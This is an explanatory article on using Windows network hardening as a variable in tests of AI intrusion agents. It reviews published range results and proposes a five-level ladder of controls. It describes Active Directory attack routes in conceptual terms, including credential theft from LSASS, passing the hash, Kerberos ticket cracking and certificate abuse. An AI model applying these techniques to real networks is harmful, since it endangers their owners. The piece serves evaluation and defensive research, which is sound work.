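# Hardening level as an experimental variable in tests of AI intrusion agents

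## Windows network hardening and tests of intrusion agents

An intrusion agent is a language model with tools that plans and carries out a network break-in autonomously. Researchers test such agents on a cyber range, an isolated network of real or virtual machines built for attack and defence exercises. The result depends on both the agent and how hard the network is to take over. Hardening makes a network harder to take over by configuring it in advance to remove or narrow routes of attack. Security staff call these settings controls, and a hardening level is a stated, checkable set of controls in force on a test network. Almost no published test runs one agent against the same network at several hardening levels, which would measure how much the controls hinder that agent.

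### Agents, ranges and runs

A language model only produces text, so software around it passes its commands to a machine and returns the output. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, describe an early agent of this kind, which splits the work between two OpenAI models. The planner keeps a nested to-do list with findings attached and picks the next task. The other model writes commands for that task, which run on an attacker's Linux machine inside the range, and reads the output. The planner then updates the list and picks another task. No human intervenes after the start. Both models are long out of date, but intrusion agents still use the same basic loop of planning, acting and reading the results.

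Their target was the Game of Active Directory (GOAD), a public practice network of five Windows servers with simulated users working in the background. Palmer and Chen, in *Automating GOAD and Live Malware Labs*, describe it as a lab with deliberate misconfigurations that allow common attacks to succeed. They deploy the whole range from a single configuration file, so anyone using that file can change one setting and rebuild the network.

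A run is one attempt by one agent. It starts from a fresh copy of the network and ends when the agent succeeds or reaches a limit. The limit can be a length of time, such as the two-hour cap that Happe and Cito (2026) give in the replication report for their paper. The limit can also be a budget of tokens, the words or word fragments that the model reads and writes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, allows 100 million tokens per run on the ranges it reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. A token budget also limits the cost of a run, but that limit depends on the model. A 100-million-token run cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

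A single run is weak evidence because results vary even when the set-up is identical. In Happe and Cito's experiment, six runs of the same two models against the same network ranged from 25 to 66 rounds of planning. They settled on six runs per configuration because further runs stopped producing new leads or new compromised accounts. AISI averages over ten runs. Happe and Cito also advise rebuilding the range after every run, because the agent can damage the network and any changes would carry over into the next run.

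Many tests begin with an assumed breach, where the attacker starts inside the network. Happe and Cito explain that some attacker will get in eventually, so testers do better to spend their effort on what happens next. An agent may start with only a network connection, with an employee's ordinary account, or with full control of one machine. Happe and Cito's agent had a connection and a list of likely user names but no passwords. Starting with full control of one machine would have spared it a good part of the work, so a fair comparison has to fix the starting access as firmly as the goal.

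### Accounts, domains and password hashes

Active Directory is Microsoft's directory service, which holds the accounts and permissions of most corporate Windows networks. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2024) calls it the most widely used system of its kind in enterprise networks and a routine target. A domain is a group of accounts and computers that share one directory, and GOAD has three domains. Servers called domain controllers store the directory and check logins against it. A forest is one or more domains that belong to a single Active Directory installation and automatically trust one another.

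A local administrator has full control of a single machine, and the account is stored only on that machine's disk, in a database called the Security Accounts Manager (SAM). A domain administrator has an account in the directory and, by default, full control of every machine in the domain. Tests of intrusion agents therefore often set domain or forest administrator access as the goal.

For either account, Windows stores a hash of the password rather than the password itself. The hash, $h = \mathrm{MD4}(p)$, is a fixed-length string computed from the password $p$ by a one-way function, so nobody can run the function backwards to get $p$. According to Microsoft's *Cached and Stored Credentials Technical Overview*, the hash is unsalted, meaning that Windows adds no random data for each account. Two machines with the same administrator password therefore have the same hash.

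An attacker can use a password's hash in place of the password because of how NTLM, an older Windows login protocol still in service, checks identity. In Microsoft's outline of the protocol, the user's computer calculates the hash $h$ from the password $p$ and then discards $p$. The server sends a random number $c$, called the challenge. The user's computer encrypts $c$ with $h$ as the key and returns the result, $r = E_h(c)$. The domain controller, or the server itself for a local account, makes the same calculation with its own copy of $h$ and compares the results. An intruder who has copied $h$ can therefore answer every challenge correctly until the owner changes the password. Security staff call this technique passing the hash. A long password makes $p$ harder to guess from $h$, but it doesn't prevent this technique, because the intruder doesn't need $p$.

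Microsoft prefers a newer protocol, Kerberos, which works with time-limited tickets. Intruders can steal and reuse those too.

### One intrusion in three links

Take an agent that starts with administrative rights on an ordinary workstation, A. It wants control of the domain.

The first link is a secret in A's memory. Windows keeps the secrets of everyone with an open session in the memory of a process called LSASS, so that users don't have to retype a password for every file share. This morning, a technician repaired A using the built-in local Administrator account and left the session open. The agent uses its rights on A to read LSASS's memory and obtains the account's password hash.

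The second link is a shared password. The IT department set up all its workstations from one master copy, so the local Administrator account on the next machine, B, has the same password and therefore the same hash. B accepts the agent's response to its challenge, and the agent is now an administrator on B. Going from one compromised machine to others inside the same network is called lateral movement.

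The third link is a domain administrator's login on B, where that account should not have been used. The administrator logged on last week to install a program, and that session is also still open. The agent reads the administrator's secret from B's memory, just as it read the first secret on A, and uses it to take control of the domain.

Windows worked as its makers intended throughout, and the openings came from administrators' choices rather than from a flaw in any program.

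Password randomization removes the second link. Microsoft's tool for it, the Local Administrator Password Solution (LAPS), gives each computer its own random password and changes it regularly, as the University of Illinois' *Active Directory, Local Administrator Password Solution* explains. The hash from A then works only on A. But LAPS manages only local accounts, so if the technician had repaired A with a domain account that also has rights on B, the agent could still have moved to B. LAPS also stores the passwords in the directory (or in Microsoft's cloud equivalent), where authorized staff can look them up. An agent that takes over one of those staff accounts can read the same passwords. Microsoft's incident responders list misconfigured LAPS among the faults they often find in real Active Directory networks.

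Credential protection is meant to stop attackers from reading secrets in memory. Its best-known feature is Credential Guard. Microsoft's *How Credential Guard works* explains that the feature moves secrets out of LSASS into a separate process that the rest of the operating system cannot read, so even a program with administrative rights cannot extract them. On B, this protects the domain administrator's secret, although an agent that controls B may still be able to act through the open session while it lasts. Credential Guard helps much less on A. Microsoft states that it does not protect the SAM, and the local Administrator's hash is on A's disk as well as in its memory, so an agent with administrative rights can take it from the disk. Protected LSASS, a separate feature that stops ordinary programs from opening the process's memory, has the same gap. Without password randomization, credential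 protection therefore blocks the first link as described, but an agent can get around it in one step.

Windows turns Credential Guard on by default from Windows 11 22H2 and Windows Server 2025 onwards, on machines that meet its requirements and are not domain controllers. Two test ranges with "default settings" can therefore differ in credential protection if they run different versions of Windows. The servers in Happe and Cito's copy of GOAD ran Windows Server 2016 and 2019, which predate this default.

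Tiering removes the third link. Microsoft's *Tier model for partitioning administrative privileges* sorts administrators by what they control: tier 0 for the directory itself, tier 1 for servers, and tier 2 for workstations. Logon rules then bar domain administrators from servers and workstations, and server administrators from workstations. No domain administrator can log on to B, so B holds no such secret. The first two links remain, so the agent can still compromise more workstations. UT Austin's *Permission Tier Model* notes that the model covers only administrative accounts, and Petri's *Why You Should Use Microsoft's Active Directory Administrative Tier Model* says that it makes moving from workstations to tier 0 harder but not impossible. An agent could, for example, use an ordinary account that has a forgotten permission to change a powerful one. Microsoft has since replaced the tiers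 with a broader scheme that includes cloud systems, described in its *Enterprise access model*, in which tier 0 becomes a "control plane". The new scheme still keeps powerful accounts off exposed machines.

With all three controls on, this particular intrusion fails, but other intrusions don't use the links that these controls break. In one of Happe and Cito's runs, the agent took over a user account in GOAD because the domain controller would issue login material for it without first requiring proof of identity, and the password was weak enough to guess offline from that material. It was an ordinary account, and the agent did not gain control of the domain with it. Random local passwords, Credential Guard and tiering would not have stopped that step, but changing the account setting or using a stronger password would have.

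### Hardening, patching, segmentation, detection and response

Reports on agent tests often use one word, "defended" or "hardened", for several kinds of protection. The three-link intrusion is a convenient way to distinguish them.

Patching repairs flaws in software. The intrusion above exploits none, so it works equally well on patched and unpatched networks. Network segmentation limits which machines can connect to each other. If workstations cannot reach one another, the agent on A has a valid hash for B but cannot present it. Both measures, like hardening, are in place before the attack, and many people would count them as hardening in a broad sense. In an experiment it is better to keep them separate from hardening, because they test different abilities. Patching hinders an agent that depends on known software flaws much more than one that can discover new flaws or needs none.

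Detection and response work during the attack. Detection uses sensors and logs to identify events such as a strange program reading LSASS. It doesn't stop the attack by itself. Palmer and Chen, for example, set the security software in their range to detect mode, which records an attack and lets it proceed. In response, a person or a program acts on the alert, for instance by cutting B off from the network. Endpoint protection, the security software on individual machines, can do some of both. Tiering, by contrast, keeps the domain administrator's secret off B even without monitoring.

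News reports easily blur the difference between how a network is configured and how it is defended during an attack. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved an AISI range only on a network with "no active defenses in place". That phrase concerns detection and response and leaves open whether the workstations shared a password, though a reader might take it to mean that the network was unprotected. AISI's own wording is more exact (its ranges lack active defenders, defensive tooling and penalties for setting off alerts), but it too concerns what happens during an attack. The word "hardened" can have the opposite effect and suggest more protection than a network has. Zero Energy, the hardened AISI network that two OpenAI models compromised, ran without Credential Guard and without a response team, according to Help Net Security's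 *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). OpenAI also uses the word in its policy for judging whether a model's cyber abilities are "Critical". One of the two sufficient conditions concerns zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws that the software's maker has not yet fixed, in "many hardened real-world critical systems". A model could meet that condition without ever passing a hash, and one that fails it might still take over a badly configured company network.

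Advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre after the Zero Energy result shows how to keep the categories distinct. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the advice has separate entries for reducing exposure to the internet, fixing vulnerabilities within hours, detecting and responding quickly, isolating and recovering compromised systems, and protecting administrator accounts. A test report could describe its range under similar headings.

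### Hardening as the variable

An experimental variable is the condition that an experimenter deliberately changes while holding the others fixed. In the running example, the experimenter keeps the same agent (model, software and token budget), starting position on A, goal of controlling the domain, and network, including its machines, users and habits. The technician's open session and the domain administrator's habit of installing programs in person also stay the same, except where a control forbids them. The experimenter changes only the three controls. All three are off at level 0, and at level 1, for example, password randomization is on.

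Let $P(\ell)$ be the probability that the agent reaches the goal within its budget at level $\ell$. The effect of the control is the difference $P(0) - P(1)$. If the agent succeeds in nine of ten runs at level 0 and three of ten at level 1 (invented figures), the estimated effect of random passwords is to reduce its success rate by about 60 percentage points, though an estimate from so few runs is subject to chance. Researchers can also compare the tokens and hours that successful runs needed at each level, and the routes they took.

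A test on a single network gives only one value of $P$, so it cannot measure the difference that hardening makes. If the agent succeeds in all ten runs on a hardened network, the controls may have slowed it greatly without exhausting its budget, it may have taken a route they do not affect, or somebody may have failed to switch them on properly. If it fails all ten, the controls may have stopped it, or it may have been unable to succeed on the unhardened network either. AISI has a related difficulty on its own ranges. When a run stalls, AISI cannot tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or could not sustain a long plan. Testing at level 0 at least shows whether the agent can complete the task without hardening.

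Comparing results from two existing ranges does not isolate the effect of hardening. AISI's The Last Ones is small and weakly defended. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Zero Energy has stronger controls and also lacks a planted path, which is a route to the goal that the builders put there on purpose. If a model solves the first range and fails on the second, either the stronger controls or the missing path could explain the failure.

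A graded comparison can measure only how much one set of controls changes one agent's chance of reaching one goal from one starting point, and how many tokens and how much time the agent uses. Even a difference of zero would be useful. If the agent still takes the domain in every run after the local passwords are randomized, it has either reached B without the shared hash or found that it never needed B, and testers can use the logs of those runs to choose which control to try next.

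## The networks used in published tests, and why hardening was left off

Researchers have tested intrusion agents on networks ranging from five practice servers to a university's 8,000 machines. None of the six tests reviewed here, published between January 2025 and October 2026, varied the hardening level. In most of them, readers cannot tell whether password randomization, credential protection and tiering were on.

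### Finding the hardening condition in a study

A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the agent was attacking. The description of the testbed should give the agent's starting position, its goal, any planted path, the setting of each control, and who or what was watching the network. Many descriptions leave out the controls, but that does not mean the controls were off. Credential Guard, for example, may have been running by default.

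Other details can sometimes show whether a control was on. dos Santos (2026), in *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration*, ran nine recent models against GOAD, the practice network that Happe and Cito had used earlier. The servers ran Windows Server 2019, which came out before Credential Guard was enabled by default, so that control was probably off unless somebody switched it on by hand. Whether password randomization was also off is unclear. The list of planted flaws includes password reuse, but it does not identify the accounts that shared a password, and randomization covers only local administrators.

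It is easier to tell that this network did not enforce tiering. In one attack, the agent took over an account that ran a database service and had full rights over Domain Admins, the group whose members administer the domain. Tiering would have kept an account with such rights off ordinary servers. But even a deliberately vulnerable lab can have some hardening. The same domain locked accounts after five wrong passwords within 30 minutes, which hinders an agent that tries to guess passwords.

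The definition of success needs the same attention. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) count a network as a success if their agent captures at least one critical asset in at least one of five runs. If the runs are independent and the agent succeeds in each with probability $p$, it succeeds on the network with probability $1-(1-p)^5$, so an agent that succeeds in 30% of its runs would succeed on about 83% of networks. By this measure, the agent succeeded on 37 of 40 networks. It succeeded in all five runs on 28 of them and captured every critical asset on nine.

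### Networks that researchers built to be taken over

The Last Ones is AISI's simulation of an attack on a small corporate network that the intruder has already entered. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses data from the original evaluation, describes the attack as a chain of 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. The agent has to explore the network, steal login credentials, move between machines and work out how an unfamiliar program works. It succeeds by copying data out of a protected internal database. The same work would take a human about 20 hours, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

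In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of its 10 runs. It averaged 22 steps over all ten, so the seven unfinished runs must have averaged about 18, not far above Claude Opus 4.6's average of 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a later checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10.

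Neither of these AISI posts gives settings for the three controls. AISI refers readers to its research paper on multi-step attack scenarios for details of the range's design. Rebuilding The Last Ones at a second hardening level would require the settings from that paper or from the builders.

GOAD has many planted routes instead of the one long chain in The Last Ones. dos Santos confirmed that all the planted flaws worked before the runs began and restored a clean copy of the network after each run. The software around the models gave them 22 specialized sub-agents for Active Directory and seven ready-made plans for multi-stage attacks. With this software, every model covered between 96% and 100% of the 14 planted kinds of attack. Without it, Claude Opus 4.8, 4.7 and 4.6 covered 54%, 39% and 21%. The paper is a single-author preprint and each figure is the median of three runs, so small differences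 between models are weak evidence, but the gap between working with and without the software is too large to dismiss for those reasons.

Singer and colleagues built MHBench, a collection of 40 networks with 22 to 50 machines each. Software generated 30 of the layouts, and the other ten are based on earlier research or reports of real attacks, including the 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax. In the Equifax-based network, the agent breaks into a web server through a known software flaw, finds passwords in a plain text file and uses them to enter the databases. Patching would remove the software flaw, but none of the three Windows controls would remove the saved passwords or address the other weaknesses the paper describes, such as a flaw in the Linux program sudo.

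### Networks that existed for other reasons

*AEGIS* (Tung, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether existing agents could write attack scenarios for CIDeX 2025, a large defence exercise. The exercise's office network had 46 machines: 30 Windows workstations, seven Windows servers, four Linux servers and five network appliances. The team, which works for Singapore's armed forces, tried Happe and Cito's agent and OpenHands, a general coding agent, both with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each agent had three runs, which lasted 2 to 5.5 hours and ended when the infrastructure failed.

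Happe and Cito's agent never got into a machine. OpenHands broke in on all three runs, but its connection dropped eight times in total and it never moved to another machine. Password randomization and tiering therefore could not have affected the results. The network kept administrators' machines in a separate compartment, but that is segmentation rather than tiering.

The largest network belonged to a university's computer science department. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) asked ten professionals and several AI agents to look for security flaws in it, all using accounts with a student's permissions. The university scans for flaws every month, patches strictly, runs firewalls on individual machines, and requires endpoint detection on its riskier systems. ARTEMIS, the team's own agent, found nine valid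 flaws and placed second overall.

The network was real and maintained, with no planted attack path, so the result is more persuasive than a practice-lab score. But finding flaws is a different goal from taking over a network. Most of the machines ran Unix, and logins went through a Linux-based Kerberos system, so LAPS and Credential Guard could have applied only to the few Windows machines. The researchers also passed confirmed flaws to IT staff for repair, so late starters may have faced a slightly harder network than early ones. Most of the professionals found the same two flaws, though, so staff probably did not repair everything right away.

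In the table, "not stated" means the main description of the network gives no setting. An appendix or configuration file may still give one.

| Network and source | Size | Starting position | Planted path | Password randomization | Credential protection | Tiering | Detection | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, AISI | Small corporate network, 32-step route | Inside | Yes | Not stated in results posts | Not stated in results posts | Not stated in results posts | None | None |
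| GOAD, Happe and Cito | 5 Windows servers, 3 domains | Network connection and possible user names | Several | Not stated | Not stated; Windows versions predate the default | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| GOAD, dos Santos | 5 Windows servers, 3 domains | Ordinary domain account | Several | Not stated | Not stated; Windows version predates the default | Off in effect | Not stated | Not stated |
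| MHBench, Singer and colleagues | 40 networks of 22 to 50 machines | Outside, in the Equifax-based network | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | None |
| CIDeX 2025, Tung and colleagues | 46 machines | No access to any machine | Not stated for the agents' runs | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated; separate compartment for administrators | Not stated | Not stated |
| University network, Lin and colleagues | About 8,000 machines, mostly Unix | Student-level account | No | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | On for riskier systems | IT staff watched for problems |

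The middle columns list almost no settings. The Last Ones, GOAD and MHBench can fairly be called weak because their builders deliberately included routes to the goal, but this does not establish that all three controls were off in each network. A researcher who uses one of these networks as level 0 has to inspect the machines first, because adding a control at level 1 will have no effect if it was already on.

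### Why evaluators left the controls off

Evaluators describe what they built more fully than what they left out, so some of the usual reasons rest on inference.

The best-supported reason for leaving hardening off is that weak models would all have scored zero, and a test that every model fails cannot be used to rank them. In 2025, every model could fail even on a network with no defenders. The best earlier system that Singer and colleagues tried captured an asset on 3 of their 40 networks. They left out defenders as a first step because they wanted to find out whether agents could attack several machines in sequence at all. According to AISI, the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks two years before Mythos Preview.

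That reason no longer applies to the strongest models, which now finish The Last Ones in a good share of runs, but it still applies to weaker ones. If a graded comparison includes a small model, level 0 has to be easy enough for that model to succeed sometimes. Otherwise $P(0)$ and $P(1)$ are both zero, and so is the estimated effect of the control, even if the control is excellent.

Step-by-step scoring also pushes builders towards a fixed route. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, describes how AISI began with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a server to find a hidden string. Their pass-or-fail results reveal little about how far a failed attempt got, so evaluators add checkpoints. Someone must know a route through the challenge to place them. SpecterOps, which AISI acknowledges for helping to build its ranges, offers scenarios with "known completion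 paths" taken from its staff's work for clients, according to its *Cyber Ranges for AI*. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* uses attack trees, diagrams of the conditions that each step depends on, to fix the paths along which evaluators measure a model.

Hardening makes this kind of score unreliable. Suppose a range awards a point for reading the domain administrator's secret from machine B. If tiering keeps that secret off B, no agent can earn the point, and an agent that reaches the domain by another route gets a low score even though it fully succeeded.

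The objection applies only to scores that follow a route. Happe and Cito counted compromised accounts, partly because GOAD's maintainers keep adding flaws and their published maps of its routes are incomplete. Singer and colleagues counted captured assets. Lin and colleagues gave each flaw points for technical difficulty plus one to eight points for severity, and deducted some if the participant confirmed the flaw without exploiting it. Counts of accounts or assets are much easier to reuse at a different hardening level than a list of 32 steps. With these counts, a failed run also earns some credit for what the agent gained, though they give less detail about where it got stuck.

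Many researchers used the labs that were available. Ghanem thinks human training is probably the largest market for cyber ranges, and says training ranges often exist to demonstrate a particular weakness. Happe and Cito describe GOAD as an industry-standard environment for teaching new penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their networks. A lab with its flaws removed would be of little use to a beginner. Ghanem adds that the people who could build more realistic ranges are busy defending real networks.

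This explains the GOAD studies well, but the obstacle is one of convenience, since researchers can change the settings of a lab that they build from configuration files. They can't undo the publication of GOAD's solutions, which are online and may have been in a model's training data. Happe and Cito searched their logs for signs of this, such as an agent using a password it had not yet found, and saw none. Newer models would need the same check, and it matters more in a graded comparison than in an ordinary test. If a model has memorized a published route and a control closes it, the model's success rate may fall much further than it would on an unfamiliar network, and the experimenter would then overestimate the control's effect.

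Cost and licence terms could explain why the test networks lacked security products, but they hardly explain why the three controls were missing. LAPS is Microsoft's own tool, and tiering consists largely of rules about who may log on where. Some software licences forbid customers from publishing test results, which would discourage a researcher from putting a commercial endpoint product in a range, but the testbed descriptions of these six studies do not mention such a clause. GOAD relies on Windows evaluation licences that last 180 days, so nobody can hand out ready-made copies, and Happe and Cito had to drop one database tool from the installation because Microsoft no longer offered it. These problems affect every hardening level equally, so they do not explain why the controls were left off.

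Virtual machines are a more serious obstacle, though only for Credential Guard, which depends on the processor's virtualization functions. Inside a virtual machine, it can use them only if the host makes them available. Ghanem says that AISI runs its ranges as virtual machines on large physical servers. Happe and Cito changed their virtualization software because plain GOAD was unstable, and infrastructure faults cut short every run that Tung and colleagues attempted. These problems don't show that Credential Guard fails in a range, but they do suggest that teams which struggled to keep ordinary ranges running were reluctant to add another dependency. AISI later left the feature off in its hardened range, Zero Energy. LAPS and tiering don't need these functions from the host, so this reason cannot explain their absence.

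Finally, an evaluator may want an upper bound, meaning the most a model could achieve under favorable conditions. Ghanem notes that AISI often has only a short time with a model before its release. When the question is whether a model could be dangerous, underestimating it is worse than overestimating it. The Last Ones suits this purpose because the agent starts inside the network, has a large token budget and is not penalized for setting off alerts. Seeking an upper bound was reasonable while models failed. But if a model succeeds in every run, the upper bound on its success rate elsewhere is 100%, which is true of any model without testing.

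### Does failure on a weak network predict failure on a hardened one?

The argument for testing on a weakly defended network is that an agent that cannot take over that network will not take over a hardened one. If the agent fails, testers do not need to build the hardened network.

The inference can be made precise. Let $R_0$ be the set of routes to the goal that are open at level 0, and $R_1$ the set at level 1. If hardening only removes routes, then $R_1 \subseteq R_0$, and every success at level 1 uses a route that was also open at level 0. Suppose too that the agent is no worse at finding and completing a route when other routes are open beside it. Then

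$$P(1) \le P(0),$$

and an agent with almost no chance at level 0 has almost no chance at level 1.

This holds for one agent with one budget on one network, and small changes to the agent can overturn it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview failed to finish Cooling Tower, AISI's range for attacks on industrial equipment. AISI reported that by May the newer checkpoint had finished it in 3 of 10 runs. Changing the software around a model can matter more than changing the model. Claude Sonnet 4 captured an asset on 3 of the 40 MHBench networks with an expert's prompt and a command line, and on 37 with Incalmo, the system Singer and colleagues designed. They also found that small models with Incalmo did better than large ones without it. A failure is therefore a result for the whole agent, and someone else may build a better agent around the same model.

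The point at which an agent fails also limits what a test shows. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of Cooling Tower and never reached the industrial equipment, so AISI warned against taking the result as evidence that the model is weak at industrial attacks. The CIDeX runs have the same limitation, because an agent that cannot get past a network's perimeter might do well if it started inside. Many networks that companies call hardened are protected mainly at the perimeter.

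An agent can also fail every run by chance. If it fails all $n$ runs, its true success rate $p$ could still be as high as the value that solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, by the usual 95% standard. That upper limit is about 26% for ten runs and about 63% for three, the number each agent had on the CIDeX network. Success rates that high would not deter an attacker who can try again.

A security product may also add a route, so the assumption that hardening only removes them can fail. For example, a company's workstations may already have different local administrator passwords, recorded on paper in a safe. An agent that obtains the password hash from machine A cannot use it on machine B. If the company then installs LAPS and mistakenly gives a large helpdesk group permission to read the stored passwords, an agent with a single helpdesk account can look up the password for B. This takes less skill than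 before, so a weak agent that failed at level 0 may succeed at level 1.

Attackers already know to look for this mistake. dos Santos lists LAPS passwords with badly set read permissions among the standard targets in Active Directory, and the study's software had a sub-agent dedicated to reading managed passwords. Endpoint protection can create a similar opening, since its management server can often run programs on every machine it protects. In a company whose workstations all share one password, LAPS would still be a large improvement even with the wrong permissions, because it closes a route that any agent with a copied hash could use, but the experimenter has to check whether the control opened other routes.

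$P(1)$ could also exceed $P(0)$ in a subtler way, because agents waste time on routes that lead nowhere. In one run by Singer and colleagues, a small model infected the same 15 web servers twice and lost 35 of the 75 minutes allowed. If a control closed off an attractive dead end, the agent might reach a productive route sooner and finish within the time limit. Nobody knows how often this happens, and it is probably rare compared with cases in which a control hinders the agent. A graded comparison would show it as a success rate that rises with hardening.

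As a rule of thumb, the experimenter can still reasonably expect an agent that has failed many times at level 0 to fail at level 1, provided the agent, budget and network stay the same and the controls open no new route. This inference is much less reliable for a later version of the model or a different company's network.

### Success on a weak network

An agent's success on an unhardened network doesn't show that it would succeed on a hardened one. The inequality $P(1) \le P(0)$ sets only an upper limit on $P(1)$, so when $P(0)$ is 1, $P(1)$ can be anything from 0 to 1.

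Two agents with the same score at level 0 can perform very differently on a hardened network. Suppose both take over the domain in ten of ten runs at level 0 by passing the shared hash from A to B. The first agent knows no other way to reach B. The second tries the hash first because it is quick, but could also search the directory for an ordinary account with a forgotten permission. Once the experimenter randomizes the local passwords, the first agent fails every run, while the second may still succeed in all ten. The difference would not appear in logs of the level 0 runs, because neither agent had any reason to try a second route.

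Real agents have also done well on one network and badly on another. Incalmo succeeded on MHBench but found nothing on the university network, where Lin and colleagues report that its fixed sequence of tasks stalled during early exploration. Happe and Cito's agent took over accounts in GOAD but failed to enter any machine in the CIDeX network, despite using a newer model. These results show that a high score on a purpose-built network may not carry over to another network, but they cannot show that hardening was responsible. Incalmo used Sonnet 4 on MHBench and GPT-5 at the university, and in both comparisons the size of the network or the starting position changed along with the defences.

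In April 2026, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but said it could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones. It also predicted that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not be used to tell the most capable models apart or follow trends. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* agrees and calls for tests with active defenders. However, RAND's own results come from capture-the-flag challenges, and it cites AISI for its claims about ranges, so its agreement is not independent confirmation.

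The later results mostly support AISI's view. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint and GPT-5.5 had only ten runs each on The Last Ones, so chance could easily have produced the gap between them in May. On GOAD, the nine models in dos Santos's test were within four percentage points of one another, but the three Claude models also tested without the special software were still far apart without it. A weak network may therefore continue to distinguish between models without such software for a while after it has stopped distinguishing between models that have it. Completion time can also show differences between models. GPT-6 Astra took over all three GOAD domains in 118 minutes, while Opus 4.6 needed 182.

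AISI said in April that it would move to hardened and defended ranges, and gave active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response as examples. All three detect or respond to an attack in progress. Adding these defenses or doubling the number of steps in The Last Ones would make the test harder and could distinguish between the strongest models again, but neither change would show whether randomizing the local passwords stops any of them.

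## Choosing the hardening levels

The three-link intrusion suggests three controls to vary: password randomization, credential protection and tiering. The designer has to choose which combinations of them to switch on, and keep everything else that affects the agent's chances the same in every network.

### What stays fixed

All the networks need the same patch date, which is the day the builders stop installing updates. If the builders update the level 3 network two months after the level 0 network, a repaired software flaw could account for a lower success rate at level 3. The date should also be recent. If it is old, flaws that vendors have since announced stay open at every level, and a new model's training data may describe them. The model could then use those flaws to take over every network without stealing a password, and the controls would appear useless. The date also limits which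 tools are available. Microsoft built LAPS into Windows with its updates of April 2023. Networks with an earlier patch date need an older version of the tool, which cannot encrypt the passwords it stores in the directory.

Topology, meaning which machines exist and which of them can connect to each other, is hard to hold fixed because tiering adds machines. Domain administrators need separate workstations that they use only for administration. If only the more hardened networks have these workstations, agents there have more machines to search. Builders can avoid this by including the workstations at every level and leaving them idle at the lower ones.

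Here the agent starts with administrative rights on workstation A. An agent that started with an employee's ordinary account would first have to gain those rights. None of the three controls is meant to prevent that, so failures at that step would not show how well the controls work. Because A belongs to the domain, it has its own account in the directory, which the agent can use to look up users, groups and permissions.

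The agent's goal is control of the domain. The proof of success should not depend on the route the agent takes, so the builders might put a random string in a file that only domain administrators can open. The goal also determines which controls can matter. If the goal were control of machine B, for instance, keeping domain administrators off B would not hinder the agent.

Detection and response need the same setting at every hardening level. Turning them off takes some work, because Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program that comes with Windows, runs by default and may block an agent's tools. A test with them off may also understate the benefit of tiering. The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners write in *Detecting and Mitigating Active Directory Compromises* (2024) that tiering forces intruders to use more complex and riskier techniques that defenders are more likely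 to notice.

### A five-level ladder

A cumulative ladder adds controls one at a time and keeps the earlier ones in place. The network described so far is too simple for this, because once the local passwords differ, the agent is stuck on A, and credential protection and tiering have nothing left to prevent. The builders need to add other routes from A.

Suppose that a helpdesk technician has a domain account with administrative rights on every workstation and has left a session open on A. Suppose also that a program on one of the servers runs under a domain account (a service account) with a guessable password. Years ago, somebody gave the service account the right to change the membership of Domain Admins and forgot about it.

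| Level | What the builders add | What the agent loses | What the agent can still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing: workstations share a local password, and administrators log on anywhere | Nothing | All three links |
| 1 | Random local passwords | The shared hash that opens B | Secrets of domain accounts in A's memory |
| 2 | Credential protection | Those secrets | Open sessions, and passwords saved in files |
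| 3 | Tiering, with dedicated administration workstations | The domain administrator's session on B | Weak service accounts, forgotten permissions, faulty certificate settings |
| 4 | Repair of known directory and certificate faults; no planted path | Every route the builders know of | Mistakes and software flaws that nobody has found |

At level 1, the agent uses the technician's secret from A's memory to access B, where the domain administrator has a session. This delays a capable agent by a few minutes.

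At level 2, the agent has to act through the two open sessions, if it can. Timing starts to matter, because an agent that arrives after the technician has logged off may find no way out of A. Credential protection does not protect a password that someone has typed into a script.

At level 3, domain administrators log on only to domain controllers and their dedicated workstations, because typing a domain administrator's password on an everyday laptop exposes it to anyone who controls the laptop. The agent can no longer find a domain administrator's session on B, so it has to look for a weakness in the directory, such as the service account. Any account in the domain can request a Kerberos ticket to a service, and the domain controller encrypts the ticket with a key derived from the service account's password. The agent can therefore test password guesses against the ticket on its own machine,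 where no lockout rule applies. The Five Eyes agencies recommend a type of service account whose 120-character password Windows changes automatically, or a password of at least 30 characters where that type of account can't be used.

At level 4, the builders make this repair and others like it. They require proof of identity before the domain controller issues any login material, which removes the weakness that Happe and Cito's agent found in GOAD. They stop ordinary users from adding computers to the domain, which Windows allows by default. They also correct the certificate settings. Active Directory can issue certificates that work in place of a password, and a badly configured certificate template may let an ordinary user obtain one in an administrator's name.

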